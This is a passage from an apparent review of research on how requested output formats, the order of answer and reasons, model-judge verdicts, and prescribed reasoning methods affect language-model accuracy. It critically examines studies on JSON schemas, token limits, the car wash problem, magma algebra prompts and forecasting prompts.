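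Merely asking for a format may make reasoning worse by shortening it, because a model that writes fewer steps to fill in a field has fewer intermediate results to build on. The structured outputs were shorter than the free-form ones 71% of the time, with a median difference of 162 tokens. Answers also changed from right to wrong most often where the format had shortened or lengthened the output most. Lee and colleagues report that about a quarter of the answers that were right in free form became wrong under a format. But they drew only one sample per question and left the model's randomness on, so some of those answers would also have changed on a second free-form run. The average losses in accuracy are better evidence, because random changes in both directions cancel out.

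The measured loss also depends on how answers are scored. Lee and colleagues first used ordinary software to extract the answers to the mathematics problems and found an average loss of 10.1 points. The loss fell to 6.6 points when another language model compared the responses with the correct answers, because the software had missed correct answers that the formats made harder to recognize.

Three of the four closed models showed little or no average loss from the format request. Claude Haiku 4.5 gained 1.2 points, while Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5.4-nano each gained 2.5. The older GPT-5-nano lost 5.2. Lee and colleagues can't tell whether the newer models' results come from training on structured output or from something else, but the results show that asking for a format doesn't lower every model's average score.

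Enforcing a format could still lower scores. On mathematics, GPT-5.4-nano lost 59 points when software enforced XML, compared with under 3 when the prompt only requested it. The model filled its answer field with placeholders such as "Proceed to solve by algebraic constraints". Enforced JSON did not cause a similar drop, so Lee and colleagues suspect that the model's developers had optimized structured output only for JSON.

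A required format can also improve reasoning by giving it structure, so free-form text isn't always the best baseline. On the logic puzzles, 16% of Olmo 3.1 32B's free-form responses were guesses with no reasoning, and a required reasoning field prevented this. Nemotron 3 Nano tended to start its free-form responses by filling in a table before working through the clues, which led to early mistakes. Requiring JSON led it to reason in sequence instead.

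### Large schemas and small token limits

In *Capacity, Not Format*, Fan (2026) proposes that a format is harmful only when the problem already takes up most of a model's capacity. The main test used 100 of the hardest problems from a set of competition mathematics problems. One prompt was an 82-character instruction to think step by step. The JSON prompt was 1,774 characters long and required the model to restate the problem, classify it, estimate its difficulty, list every known value with its unit and role, anticipate pitfalls, describe and verify each step, propose an alternative method and consider edge cases before giving its final answer.

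A drop in accuracy under such a prompt could come from the extra content or from the JSON. To separate them, Fan wrote a prose prompt that asked for the same content under plain headings, with no syntax to obey. These are the mean accuracies over three runs:

| Model | Think step by step | Same content in prose | Same content in JSON |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 89.3% | 89.0% | 88.7% |
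| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 88.7% | 80.7% | 52.5% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 62.3% | 53.7% | 34.3% |

Sonnet was unaffected. Haiku lost 8 points when it had to supply the extra content, and another 28 when that content had to be in JSON. Fan attributes the 28-point drop to Haiku having to reason and format at the same time.

But the main experiment limited each response to 2,048 tokens, and Haiku reached that limit on 49 of the 100 problems. It got 45 of those 49 wrong. Since it solved about 53 problems in that run, it must have solved nearly all of the 51 it finished. When Fan raised the limit, Haiku's accuracy rose to 81.7% at 4,096 tokens and 84.0% at 8,192.

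That is higher than the 80.7% Haiku scored with the prose version. A longer limit might have raised the prose score too, so the comparison isn't clean, but it leaves little reason to think that JSON syntax interferes with Haiku's reasoning. Most of the famous 36-point gap came from cutting Haiku off mid-sentence. The 4.7-point gap that remains from the short prompt could easily be chance with only 100 problems.

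The token limit may also explain the errors that Fan analyzed. Fan examined 35 problems that Haiku solved with the short prompt but not in JSON, classified 20 of the failures as omitted reasoning, and suggests that Haiku stopped its derivations early to fill in the fields. If these failures come from the same run, as the totals suggest, nearly all 35 responses hit the token limit. Haiku would then have left out the reasoning because it ran out of tokens.

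GPT-4o-mini's results are better evidence for Fan's theory, because the model never reached the limit and its score rose only from 34% to 36% when Fan raised the limit. So something about the large schema did harm its reasoning, and judging by the prose comparison, the format accounts for about 19 of the 28 lost points. But the size of the schema mattered a great deal, and JSON itself barely lowered the score. In a separate batch, GPT-4o-mini scored 59.0% with no schema, 58.3% with a two-field schema, 47.1% when it also had to break its work into structured steps, and 36.3% with the full schema.

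Fan found a similar pattern on other tasks. When required to answer in JSON, GPT-4o-mini scored 24 points lower on tracking objects that people swap and 19 points lower on a broad multiple-choice exam. Across four models and four of the harder benchmarks, requiring JSON lowered scores more for models that had done worse on the other benchmarks, as the capacity theory predicts. The effect also varied by subject. Haiku gained 15 points on the exam's law questions, perhaps because the schema made it analyse each option, but lost 13 on physics.

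"Capacity" is hard to define, however. Sonnet and Haiku solved almost the same share of the hard problems with the short prompt, so accuracy can't explain why only Haiku's performance collapsed. Fan points to efficiency instead. On problems that both models solved, Sonnet used a median of 94 tokens and Haiku used 665. This explains why Haiku ran out of tokens more simply than competition for a general mental resource would.

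The evidence that format doesn't affect Sonnet is also weaker than it looks. When Fan later repeated one of the experiments with the large schema, Sonnet scored 60% and 63%, down from 93%, while its scores under the other conditions stayed stable. Fan attributes the drop to changes on the provider's servers. That may be right, but the scores fell only when Sonnet had to fill in a large schema, so this is still a format effect, at least in the system customers were using at the time.

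A small loss from JSON is plausible for the strongest model in the study, Claude Opus 4.7, but the evidence is too weak to establish it. Opus solved 128 of 133 AIME problems (96.2%) with the short free-form prompt and 121 (91.0%) in JSON, and Fan concludes that frontier models are not immune. It solved ten problems only in free form and three only in JSON. If the format made no difference, a split at least that uneven would still arise by chance about 9% of the time. A set of graduate science questions showed a similar gap of 4 points, also not significant. Pooling the two sets gives a significant result (p = 0.024), but Fan chose to pool them after seeing the data, and the effect is no longer significant when a third, much harder set of 500 problems is added.

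All the samples are small. Fan's error margins mostly measure how much a model's scores vary when it repeats the same 100 problems, so they don't show how much the scores would vary with different problems.

### Why two studies disagree about Haiku 4.5

Lee and colleagues found that Haiku 4.5 did no worse with structured output, while Fan found that it scored 36 points lower. Both used competition mathematics and put the instructions in the prompt, but their schemas and token limits differed, which may explain the apparent contradiction. Lee and colleagues used a schema with only two fields, one for reasoning and one for the answer, and a limit of 8,192 tokens. Fan's most quoted result combined a larger schema with a quarter of that limit.

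| Study | Problems | Schema | Token limit | Free form | JSON |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues | Mixed difficulty | Two fields | 8,192 | 91.8% | 92.9% |
| Fan | Hardest level | Two fields | Presumably 2,048 | 86.0% | 90.3% |
| Fan | Hardest level | Full schema | 2,048 | 88.7% | 52.5% |
| Fan | Hardest level | Full schema | 8,192 | 88.7% | 84.0% |

The table's second row explains most of the conflict. In Fan's tests, Haiku does no worse with a small schema like the one Lee and colleagues used, even on the hardest problems. So neither difficulty nor the use of JSON is enough to explain the disagreement.

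Difficulty does matter in combination with the other two factors. On GSM8K, Haiku scored 96.0% with both the short prompt and the full schema, because solutions to school problems are short enough to leave room for all the extra fields. Hard problems need long solutions, and adding the full schema's fields pushes the response past 2,048 tokens about half the time.

The studies measured different things, and their results largely agree where their conditions overlap. A response cut off at the token limit may look like a reasoning failure in the final score, so someone building software on Haiku should check how often this happens before blaming the format. They should also consider whether every field is worth the tokens it uses. A schema that requires a difficulty estimate and an alternative method changes the task as well as the format.

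This does not account for the results for open-weight models. Lee and colleagues found that these models still did worse with two fields and the larger token limit. Qwen3-8B, for example, lost 9.1 points on mathematics when the prompt only asked for JSON.

### A study that finds almost no effect

Yuan and colleagues tested whether the format causes any change in accuracy. They ran GPT-4o on eight tasks, including mathematics, financial inference and code, and requested plain text, JSON, XML or YAML (another notation for labelled fields). Every prompt asked for reasoning and an answer, which the structured formats put in separate fields. They also varied the persona in the system prompt and combined the evidence across versions, so that the results wouldn't depend on one prompt.

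Their analysis uses causal diagrams to distinguish effects of the format, effects of the instruction and effects of both, but each conclusion depends on ordinary significance tests. They found no effect of the format in 43 of 48 scenarios, which are 24 combinations of task and format, each judged against two thresholds of significance. Two combinations showed an effect at the 5% threshold and three at the 10% threshold. Chance alone would produce about one and two respectively, so even the few positive results might be false alarms. One of them was an improvement, from 94.0% to 97.7% on the letter-joining task with YAML.

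Yuan and colleagues' claim of "no causal impact" is still too strong. GPT-4o scored over 95% on GSM8K and 99% on a task about shuffled objects, so those tests contained few problems hard enough to reveal a weakness. On questions about computer operations, accuracy rose from 25% in plain text to 33% in JSON, which they counted as no effect because the difference was not statistically significant. A test that can miss an 8-point difference can't establish that a format is harmless, but these results do show that two-field formats rarely cause the large losses that Tam and colleagues reported, at least in GPT-4o on these tasks.

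Smaller models were more sensitive, with effects in 7 of 24 scenarios. On some tasks they produced the requested format less than half the time. OpenAI's reasoning model o3 was consistently unaffected.

When several answers are equally good, a required format can change which one a model gives. The studies above all measure accuracy, so they can't detect this change. *Structured Output Collapses Answer Diversity Across 44 Language Models* (2026) asked models for things like the name of a tree, in prose and in structured formats. Average surprisal, which is higher for less common answers, fell from 1.80 bits in prose to 1.58 bits in structured formats. Most models changed too little to detect individually. Six changed significantly, all towards the most common answers, and the largest shifts came from models whose answers had been the most distinctive.

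### Reasoning first and formatting afterwards

Lee and colleagues tried two ways to separate reasoning from formatting. In one, the model answered freely, then converted its answer to the required format in a second pass. In the other, the model wrote a reasoning trace before its formatted response. Compared with formatting in a single pass without a trace, the second pass significantly improved accuracy in 42 of 72 comparisons and worsened it in 2. The trace improved accuracy in 43 and worsened it in 11, so it was riskier, especially on the logic puzzles.

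Writing a trace usually makes a model more accurate whatever the output format, so the fairer comparison is with free-form answers that also followed a trace. Against that baseline, the format's average effect was between −3 and +4 points in all but one combination of model and task. The model had the format request in its input while it wrote the trace, but on average it hardly mentioned the format there. Format constraints are therefore probably a minor concern for reasoning models on most problems, provided they apply only to the response.

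The second pass seems to have done more than change the format. For Qwen3-8B, it raised accuracy on the science questions about 7 points above the free-form answers it was supposed to convert. Perhaps it completed some answers the first pass had left unfinished, or stated them in a way the scoring software could recognize. Either way, some of the apparent recovery did not come from separating reasoning from formatting.

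Fan's version of this remedy, delayed formatting, puts both stages into one prompt. The model first solves the problem in natural language, then rewrites the solution as JSON. Haiku scored 82.0% this way, compared with 54.3% when it filled in the large schema as it reasoned, and GPT-4o-mini scored 56.7% compared with 37.4%. However, the JSON in the delayed prompt had only three main fields, so the experiment changed the schema's size as well as the timing. When Haiku reasoned inside a schema of similar size, with no delay, it scored 86.0%, which suggests that the smaller schema explains its recovery. GPT-4o-mini scored only 47.1% under that condition, well below 56.7%, so the delay probably did help it.

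The worst results come from interfaces that force a model to answer a hard problem before it has written any reasoning. Function calling lets a model pass structured arguments to software, and a developer can force the model to make such a call. When Fan did this with GPT-4o-mini, it wrote only the arguments and solved 10% of the hard problems, compared with 60% in free form. When the call was optional, the model usually didn't make one and scored 57%. Function calling isn't always harmful. Yuan and colleagues found that GPT-4o did better with it than with format instructions on five of their eight datasets.

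There is a theoretical reason to expect a restrictive output format to make reasoning worse. *CRANE* (Banerjee et al., 2025) proves that if a grammar permits only a finite set of outputs and no reasoning tokens, the model can solve only problems in TC⁰, as Lee and colleagues report. A transformer that answers immediately has the same limit. A grammar that accepts only "yes" or "no", for example, gives the model nowhere to record an intermediate result. The theorem doesn't apply to a schema with an open-ended reasoning field, where the model can write its steps, so the theorem can't explain the losses that Lee and colleagues measured with two-field schemas.

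*CRANE* adds rules to the grammar so that the output can contain free-text reasoning as well as the strictly formatted part. Fan describes this as preserving the reasoning while keeping the syntax correct. Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026) let the model write freely until it produces a particular trigger token, after which the software starts to block tokens. Both methods need just one pass, unlike answering first and converting afterwards, which roughly doubles the number of tokens.

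These remedies work less well when the task is the writing itself. When Lee and colleagues asked five models to write in LaTeX, a language model judge scored the results about 5 to 16 points lower than free-form writing. Stripping out the LaTeX commands before judging made little difference, so the writing itself had become worse. Writing first and converting afterwards recovered much of the loss, but a reasoning trace didn't close the gap and sometimes widened it. A model that has planned an essay still has to write all of it in LaTeX, whereas it can finish solving an equation before writing any JSON.

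## Does it matter whether the conclusion comes before the reasons?

A language model writes from left to right, so the order of two fields in a schema determines whether the reasons are already in its input when it writes the answer. Suppose a hall has 14 rows of 23 seats, 37 of them broken, and someone asks how many people can sit down. A developer could request the same two fields in either order:

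```
{"reasons": "14 × 23 = 322, and 322 − 37 = 285", "answer": 285}
{"answer": 295, "reasons": "14 × 23 = 332, and 332 − 37 = 295"}
```

In the first line, the model only has to copy 285 from the calculation it has just written. In the second, it has to multiply and subtract in a single pass, and in this invented case it wrongly answers 295. It then writes its reasons with 295 already in its input, which makes it more likely to produce a faulty multiplication that leads to that number. The model might instead calculate correctly and contradict itself, but the answer field would still contain 295.

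The two orders correspond to two ways of splitting up the same probability:

$$P(\text{reasons} \mid \text{question}) \times P(\text{answer} \mid \text{question, reasons})$$

$$P(\text{answer} \mid \text{question}) \times P(\text{reasons} \mid \text{question, answer})$$

If a model's probabilities were perfectly coherent, these products would be equal and swapping the fields would not change how often each answer appeared. But when the answer comes first, the model would need to work out, before writing anything, what answer its reasons would have led to on average. It may manage this for an easy question, but a long calculation runs into the limit on how much a transformer can compute in one pass. The order should therefore matter most for questions that benefit most from written steps.

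Yu, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Out of Order*, tested the effect of order on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an ordinary left-to-right model. When it had to answer before reasoning, its accuracy on GSM8K problems fell sharply, to about 23%. The abstract describes this as a 67% relative drop, which implies about 70% accuracy with the reasoning first, but the chart appears to show a drop of 67 percentage points, which implies about 90%.

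LLaDA, a diffusion language model, got about 55% of the same GSM8K problems right whether the answer or the reasoning came first. It starts with a fully masked response and fills in the tokens it is most confident about, wherever they are in the text. On a separate set of arithmetic problems, it filled in the answer after about 10 of 256 steps when it only had to add three numbers, but after about 203 steps for the hardest formula. It could therefore write much of the reasoning before filling in an answer placed above it, though it still got nearly all of the hardest problems wrong. Dream, a diffusion model built from the weights of a left-to-right model, still lost a lot of accuracy when it had to answer first, so training matters as well as architecture.

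The earlier *Order Matters in Hallucination* (2024) asked models the same question in two ways, requesting either the correct option first or the logic first, and found that the two answers often disagreed. It proposed using this disagreement to test a model's reliability, since at least one of two conflicting answers must be wrong.

### When the model has already thought

With a reasoning model, we can't infer the order of the thinking from the order of the fields. If the trace already contains "322 − 37 = 285", the model can copy 285 into the answer field whether that field comes first or last, so field order probably has little effect on accuracy. Lee and colleagues found that formats in general reduced accuracy only slightly once a model had written a trace, but they didn't vary the order of the fields.

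This also changes what the "reasons" field is. Both fields now come after the trace, so even reasons that precede the answer may be a write-up of a decision the model has already made. (A model may have settled on an answer before writing any text at all, which is a separate problem.)

A developer who relies on this should check that the thinking takes place. In the second of two studies described below, setting the temperature (how randomly the model picks its tokens) switched off extended thinking in Claude Sonnet 4.6. Forced function calling can also prevent a model from writing out its reasoning, as Fan found with GPT-4o-mini.

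### The car wash problem

In early 2026 a simple question spread online because many chatbots got it wrong. Someone wants to wash their car, the car wash is 100 metres away, and they ask whether to walk or drive. They should drive, because the car has to be there.

*Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality* (Jo, 2026) tested six prompts on Claude Sonnet 4.5, with 20 runs each. Three of them prescribed STAR (Situation, Task, Action, Result), a framework that job candidates use to structure interview answers. A follow-up, *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (Jo, 2026), put the same four steps into the much longer prompt of InterviewMate, an interview coaching product, and ran it on Claude Sonnet 4.6.

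| Prompt | Model | Recommended driving |
|---|---|---|
| Question alone | Sonnet 4.5 | 0 of 20 |
| Expert role | Sonnet 4.5 | 0 of 20 |
| Expert role and facts about the user | Sonnet 4.5 | 6 of 20 |
| Expert role and STAR | Sonnet 4.5 | 17 of 20 |
| Expert role, STAR and facts about the user | Sonnet 4.5 | 19 of 20 |
| All of these and simulated retrieved context | Sonnet 4.5 | 20 of 20 |
| Expert role and STAR, about 10 lines | Sonnet 4.6 | 20 of 20, then 100 of 100 |
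| STAR in a prompt of over 60 lines, first profile | Sonnet 4.6 | 0 of 20 |
| STAR in a prompt of over 60 lines, second profile | Sonnet 4.6 | 6 of 20 |

Jo attributes the success of STAR to the Task step. In all 17 correct responses with the role and STAR alone, the model described the task as getting the car to the car wash, while in the three failures it described the task in terms of the person. This fits the idea that the model used its own written goal to reach the answer. But a model already likely to answer "walk" might also be more likely to write a task about the person, and Jo didn't test this by editing the Task line. Jo also didn't test a simple instruction to reason before answering, so the study can't show whether STAR is better than "think step by step".

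Jo also reports a "recovery paradox," in which the model, when asked how the car would get washed, was less likely to correct a wrong answer if it had written that answer with STAR. In the condition with only the role and STAR, the evidence for this is three wrong answers, two of which the model corrected.

In the follow-up, which is more relevant to the question of order, Jo argues that the longer prompt made the model state its conclusion before working through STAR, and blames instructions such as "Lead with specifics" and "Point first". But "Point first" doesn't appear in the full prompt that Jo prints, and leading with specifics isn't the same as leading with the conclusion.

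The experiment did not separate the effect of order from the effects of prompt length and several other changes. The longer prompt made the model play a job candidate, gave it a professional background and asked for most answers in 30 to 60 words, which leaves little space for four steps. The two profiles gave significantly different results under the same style instructions, so something besides order affected the answer. Jo never tested Sonnet 4.6 without STAR, so we don't know how much the four steps contributed to its perfect score.

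With the first profile, none of the 20 responses mentioned anywhere that the car has to be there. If order were the whole problem, we would expect the model to answer "walk" and then mention this in its STAR steps, so the reasoning seems to have been missing or poor rather than late. Order is a more plausible explanation with the second profile, where seven responses mentioned that the car has to be there but only two of those seven counted as recommending driving.

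Jo's best evidence that order matters is one response from a separate manual test. The response opened with the short answer "Walk", went through the STAR steps, which established that the car had to be there, and ended by telling the user to drive. The opening answer clearly came too early. But Jo is wrong to call the later steps a rationalization of that answer, because they overturned it.

A cleaner test would be to add one sentence to the 10-line prompt, telling the model to give its recommendation first.

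### A template that puts the answer first

Qian, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From "Thinking" to "Justifying"*, recommend the opposite order, in which the model states its conclusion and then defends it. They borrow this convention from legal and military writing. They tested four open-weight models with 12 to 14 billion parameters on yes-or-no questions about financial news, consumer contracts, hearsay evidence and biomedical research. Their conclusion-first template scored 83.9% on average, compared with 78.6% for chain of thought and 80.9% for answering only yes or no.

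The template has the model answer twice. The model first gives an "answer preview", then lists key facts, analyses them, and writes a conclusion ending in "My answer is:" with yes or no. The paper doesn't specify which answer was scored. If it was the last one, the model had already written its facts and analysis before giving it, as in chain of thought.

The ablations, in which Qian and colleagues removed parts of the template, suggest that they did score the last answer. Average accuracy fell to 61.4% without the instructions for a separate conclusion, and to 51.0% without any instructions about how to present the answer. The second figure is about 30 points below what the same models achieved when asked for just one word. The scoring software probably looked for an answer at the end and often failed to find one, since losing a few headings is unlikely to have made the models that much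 worse at the questions.

This casts some doubt on the 5.3-point gain over chain of thought too, because the chain-of-thought prompt didn't specify how to write the final answer, and reasons-first output can be harder for software to read. *Evaluating Explanation-Driven Vision-Language Reasoning via Generation Order Interventions* (2026) found that when models answered questions about images, putting the rationale first caused more parsing problems until fine-tuning made the format consistent.

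Three of the four models have no separate thinking stage, so they wrote the preview without writing any reasoning first. The fourth, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, is a reasoning model, and the paper doesn't say whether it wrote a reasoning trace before the preview.

The two sets of findings therefore don't conflict. On Qian and colleagues' questions, models did better answering directly than with chain of thought, so answering early risked little accuracy, whereas Sonnet 4.5 never got the car wash question right without extra help. The template also gives the model a second chance to answer. The response that began with "Walk" and ended with "drive" would count as correct if only the last answer were scored. Neither study shows that committing to an answer first makes the answer better. Qian and colleagues could test this by scoring the preview and the conclusion separately.

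### Scores and verdicts from model judges

Developers often use one model to grade another's output, and these model judges usually return a score or verdict with an explanation. Grading rarely involves a calculation, so it is less obvious that the explanation should come first.

The order can change the score a model gives. In *LLM as a Scorer*, Chen, Chu and Nakayama (2024) had GPT models rate the problems in 25 sets of dialogues from 1 (none) to 10 (severe). The models answered in JSON with the fields "score" and "reasons", and the researchers swapped the order of the fields. A June 2023 version of GPT-4 averaged 5.34 when it wrote the reasons first and 3.26 when it wrote the score first, even though the reasons were similar. The averages for a version from that November hardly differed (7.54 and 7.69). The researchers thought that reasons-first ratings might be more comprehensive, but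 they didn't compare them with human ratings, so the experiment can't show which order was more accurate.

In that study, writing the reasons first generally made the judges harsher. The schema told them to "point out the issues", so a judge that followed the instruction had a list of faults in its input when it chose a score. *SAS-Bench* (2025), a benchmark for grading short exam answers, instead reports that models tended to give inflated or biased overall scores when they scored each step first. It therefore puts the overall score first. Perhaps the direction of the shift depends on what the judge is told to look for when it writes its reasons.

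In *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) compared these orders more directly. Their judges decided whether answers to medical and scientific questions met particular criteria, and explained their verdict beforehand, afterward or not at all. Giving the verdict first produced the highest accuracy in five of eight settings. That is weak evidence of a general advantage, especially as the reference verdicts came from a majority vote of three stronger models rather than from people. The change in the type of error is more informative. Judges were more lenient when they gave the verdict first than when they explained first, recognizing more of the criteria that an answer met but missing more of its failures.

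Zhang and colleagues also used the verdicts as rewards to train other models. Verdict-first judging gave the best or tied-best average result in 12 of 16 comparisons, and its advantage was clearest with the smaller judge, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. In one comparison on science questions, the trained model scored 0.302 when this judge explained first, 0.340 when it gave no explanation and 0.346 when it explained afterwards. Most of the gain there came from removing the explanation before the verdict. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a weak judge can write a mistaken critique and then follow it. The larger judge, GPT-OSS-20B, showed no consistent advantage from giving its verdict first.

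*Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) took judges that normally explained themselves before deciding and told them to give only a verdict. Their judgments became less consistent in most cases, so judges are not necessarily better off without reasoning. The experiment removed the explanation instead of moving it after the verdict, but if a judge has no thinking stage, in either case no written explanation can inform the verdict.

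An explanation written after the verdict can still look better. In seven of Zhang and colleagues' eight settings, another model rated the explanation as supporting the verdict more often when the verdict came first. We would expect this even from a bad judge, because models generate text from left to right, so the verdict is already in the input and the judge only has to write an explanation that agrees with it.

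## Do prescribed methods of analysis make answers more accurate?

A prescribed method of analysis sets the steps a model should follow, whereas "think step by step" leaves that choice to the model. For example, the model may be instructed to start from a base rate, look for a counterexample before trying a proof, or weigh the evidence against each of several diagnoses. On questions with checkable answers, such methods have helped less than one would expect given that they are usually borrowed from human experts, and a few respected ones have made answers worse.

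### What a method can add, and how it can mislead

At its simplest, a method reminds the model of a step it tends to skip. *Cognitive Foundations for Reasoning and Their Manifestation in LLMs* (Li, Kargupta and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4.1 to look for 28 elements of reasoning, such as verification, in about 192,000 traces from 18 models. It also compared models with people on 30 shared problems. On those problems, models devoted a 71% smaller share of their reasoning to checking individual steps in wrong traces than in correct ones. Models also tended to start building a solution before they had picked out the relevant facts, whereas successful traces began with the facts. An instruction to list the facts, solve the problem and check the result addresses both habits, though it may not correct them. Perhaps models check more on problems that are easy to check, and would have got those right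 anyway.

A method can also break a problem into parts, but so can plain step-by-step reasoning. To show that the method itself improves accuracy, researchers have to compare it with a plain request to reason, and ideally also with a prompt of the same length that contains no method.

The main danger is that a model can satisfy a method's criteria with plausible text. A model told to "verify your result" can write a sentence that reads like a verification whether or not the result is right. Li, Kargupta and colleagues had GPT-4.1 score the logical coherence of reasoning from 0 to 2. People's correct reasoning scored 0.79 points higher than their incorrect reasoning, but for models the gap was only 0.18. A rule such as "make sure your argument is consistent" would therefore fail to catch most of a model's wrong arguments.

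A method can also contain more rules than the model can apply, or rules that don't suit the problem. All of these difficulties came up in a competition on abstract algebra.

### Four theories and fifty algebra problems

*Less Is More* (Cázares, 2026) tested more than 40 prompts on problems about magmas. A magma is a set with one operation, ⋆, that combines any two elements into an element of the set. The operation doesn't have to follow any other rules, so x ⋆ y need not equal y ⋆ x. The task in each problem is to determine whether every magma that satisfies one given equation also satisfies a second.

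Suppose the first equation says that order doesn't matter, x ⋆ y = y ⋆ x, and the second says that grouping doesn't matter, (x ⋆ y) ⋆ z = x ⋆ (y ⋆ z). The answer is FALSE, and a magma with two elements, 0 and 1, shows it. Let 1 ⋆ 1 = 0 and let every other combination give 1. Order never matters in this magma, but (0 ⋆ 0) ⋆ 1 = 1 ⋆ 1 = 0, while 0 ⋆ (0 ⋆ 1) = 0 ⋆ 1 = 1. A TRUE answer, by contrast, needs an argument that covers every magma, including infinite ones.

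With no guidance, the main model, GPT-OSS-120B, solved 59.75% of 400 hard problems. About half of the problems were TRUE, but the model answered TRUE far too often, so it got 82.6% of the TRUE problems right and only 38.0% of the FALSE ones.

Four of the prompts gave the model a theoretical framework for comparing the equations. Cázares tested them on 50 of the problems. The model scored 68% on those 50 without guidance.

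| Framework | Accuracy | Change | Change in problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power-level prior | 70% | +2 points | 1 more |
| Knowledge-base rewriting | 62% | −6 points | 3 fewer |
| Semantic invariants | 60% | −8 points | 4 fewer |
| Tree structure | 58% | −10 points | 5 fewer |

Cázares writes that all four frameworks lowered accuracy, but the paper's table shows that one raised it. The other three results are weak evidence of harm. Even if the framework with the largest drop turned five right answers into wrong ones and corrected none, a split that uneven would arise by chance about 6% of the time. Scores could also change when the same experiment is repeated, and one of the other prompts scored 73.9% on one run and 79.7% on another. Three of the four frameworks scored higher than the 59.75% from the full set of problems, but that comparison isn't fair either, because the scores come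 from different sets of problems.

Cázares's explanation is that a model given a framework writes a plausible argument that meets the framework's criteria and commits to TRUE, even when a small counterexample exists. In the example above, a model looking for invariants might notice that each equation has the same variables on both sides and take this as support for TRUE. But this match doesn't prove that the first equation implies the second, because the test can only disprove the implication when the equations don't match.

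But there is little evidence for this account. The main results table gives separate scores for TRUE and FALSE problems for only one of the four frameworks, the one that did slightly better. One contestant also reported about 70% on all three competition models with a single prompt grounded in theory. Cázares mentions this as a reason to study such prompts further. The result is unpublished, but it counts against any general rule that theory lowers scores.

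Accuracy can also rise without better analysis. The model leaned towards TRUE, so anything that pushed it towards FALSE could help. A prompt that told it to expect FALSE scored 70%, the same as the best theoretical framework. Cázares also merged a prompt that was better on FALSE problems with one that was better on TRUE problems. The merged prompt scored roughly the average of the two on each type of problem, with almost no gain in overall accuracy. The original prompts had probably changed how readily the model answered TRUE or FALSE, and the merged prompt fell somewhere in between.

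### A rule that fires too early

The most successful prompt scored 79.25% on the 400 problems and improved the results for both TRUE and FALSE. It supplied tables of small magmas to try as counterexamples, but had the model look for a shortcut first. If a magma satisfies x = y ⋆ z, every element equals the same y ⋆ z, so the magma has only one element. Every equation holds in a one-element magma, so the answer is TRUE and the model can stop.

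An earlier prompt scored 71.8%, and Cázares attributes the improvement to putting this check before the tables. But the new prompt was also 476 bytes longer, so order wasn't the only difference.

The gain did not carry over to the organisers' evaluation. The winning prompt scored 55.5% there, slightly below the 56.3% for no prompt, and the earlier one scored 65.3%. (The paper reports changes of −4.3 and +5.6 points because it subtracts the local baseline. Against the organisers' baseline, the changes are −0.8 and +9.0.) On a second set of hard problems, both prompts did worse than no prompt, by 8.3 and 15.3 points.

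Cázares suspects that the shortcut made the model commit to TRUE before it had considered any counterexample. A correct shortcut couldn't cause wrong answers this way, because every problem that passed the check would be TRUE. As worded in the paper, though, the check requires only that a variable appear exactly once on one side of the equation. The equation x = x ⋆ y passes, since y appears once, but a magma of any size satisfies it if ⋆ returns the element on its left. In such a magma 0 ⋆ 1 is 0 and 1 ⋆ 0 is 1, so order matters. A model that applied the check literally would therefore wrongly conclude that x = x ⋆ y implies x ⋆ y = y ⋆ x.

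Prescribed methods in general carry this risk. An expert who applies a rule of thumb usually notices when it gives a silly result, but a model instructed to stop as soon as it has a result has no chance to notice.

Long sets of rules caused a different problem. One 4,306-byte prompt sorted equations by their structure. With it, GPT-OSS scored 78.3% on the set the prompt was designed for, where 65% of the answers were FALSE, but 60% on a balanced set. Llama 3.3 70B answered FALSE to every problem under the same prompt. A 289-byte hint worked better for Llama, which solved 60% of 50 problems with it, compared with 52% without guidance. GPT-OSS scored 54% with the longest prompt, at 4,878 bytes, which was its lowest score among the prompts in the main table.

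Following a method also takes tokens. With the winning prompt, Gemma 4 31B scored 50% under a limit of 2,048 output tokens and 85% under a limit of 8,192, though this test used just 20 problems. Under the shorter limit, it ran out of tokens while searching for counterexamples and defaulted to answering TRUE. Haiku's apparent failure with large JSON schemas had much the same cause.

### What happens when a model is told to forecast like a Bayesian

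Forecasting is a good test of prescribed methods because expert forecasters have unusually explicit ones. *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities* (Schoenegger, Jones and colleagues, 2025) compared 37 prompts with a control that asked only for a probability. The study tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.5 Haiku, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B on 100 yes-or-no questions that were settled in December 2024, after all four models' training data ended.

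They measured accuracy with the Brier score, the average squared distance between the forecasts and what happened:

$$\text{Brier score} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i - o_i)^2$$

Here $p_i$ is the forecast probability, and $o_i$ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 70% scores 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it doesn't, and a forecast of 50% always scores 0.25. The models averaged about 0.216 over all prompts, only a little better than forecasting 50% every time.

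| What the prompt added | Change in Brier score | Significant in the main analysis |
|---|---|---|
| In how many of 100 similar cases would this happen? | −0.014 | No |
| Start from the historical frequency, then adjust | −0.011 | No |
| Reason step by step | −0.011 | No |
| The question, repeated | −0.005 | No |
| A warning against overconfidence | 0.000 | No |
| The promise of a $100 tip | +0.006 | No |
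| Start from a prior and update it on each new fact | +0.030 | Yes |
| Write five candidate answers and pick the best | +0.033 | Yes |

None of the 37 prompts significantly improved the forecasts in the main analysis. In a simpler analysis, the base-rate prompt, the question about 100 similar cases and a prompt to state a general principle first did significantly improve them. But that analysis treats the forecasts as independent, although four models answered the same 100 questions, and Schoenegger and colleagues call it less robust.

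The study had no control matched for length, but two other prompts in the table can serve as substitutes. Repeating the question lengthens the prompt without adding a method, and this accounts for nearly half of the base-rate prompt's small gain. A plain request for steps accounts for all of it. So even if the gain is real, there's no sign that starting from a base rate helped more than just reasoning first.

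The Bayesian prompt hurt accuracy much more than the base-rate prompt helped it. An increase of 0.030 would erase most of the models' advantage over always saying 50%. Prompt length can't explain the harm, since other prompts of several sentences did none. Schoenegger and colleagues suggest that the models imitated the form of Bayesian updating without doing the probabilistic reasoning.

One way this could go wrong is by counting the same evidence twice. Bayes' rule says that each new fact multiplies the odds:

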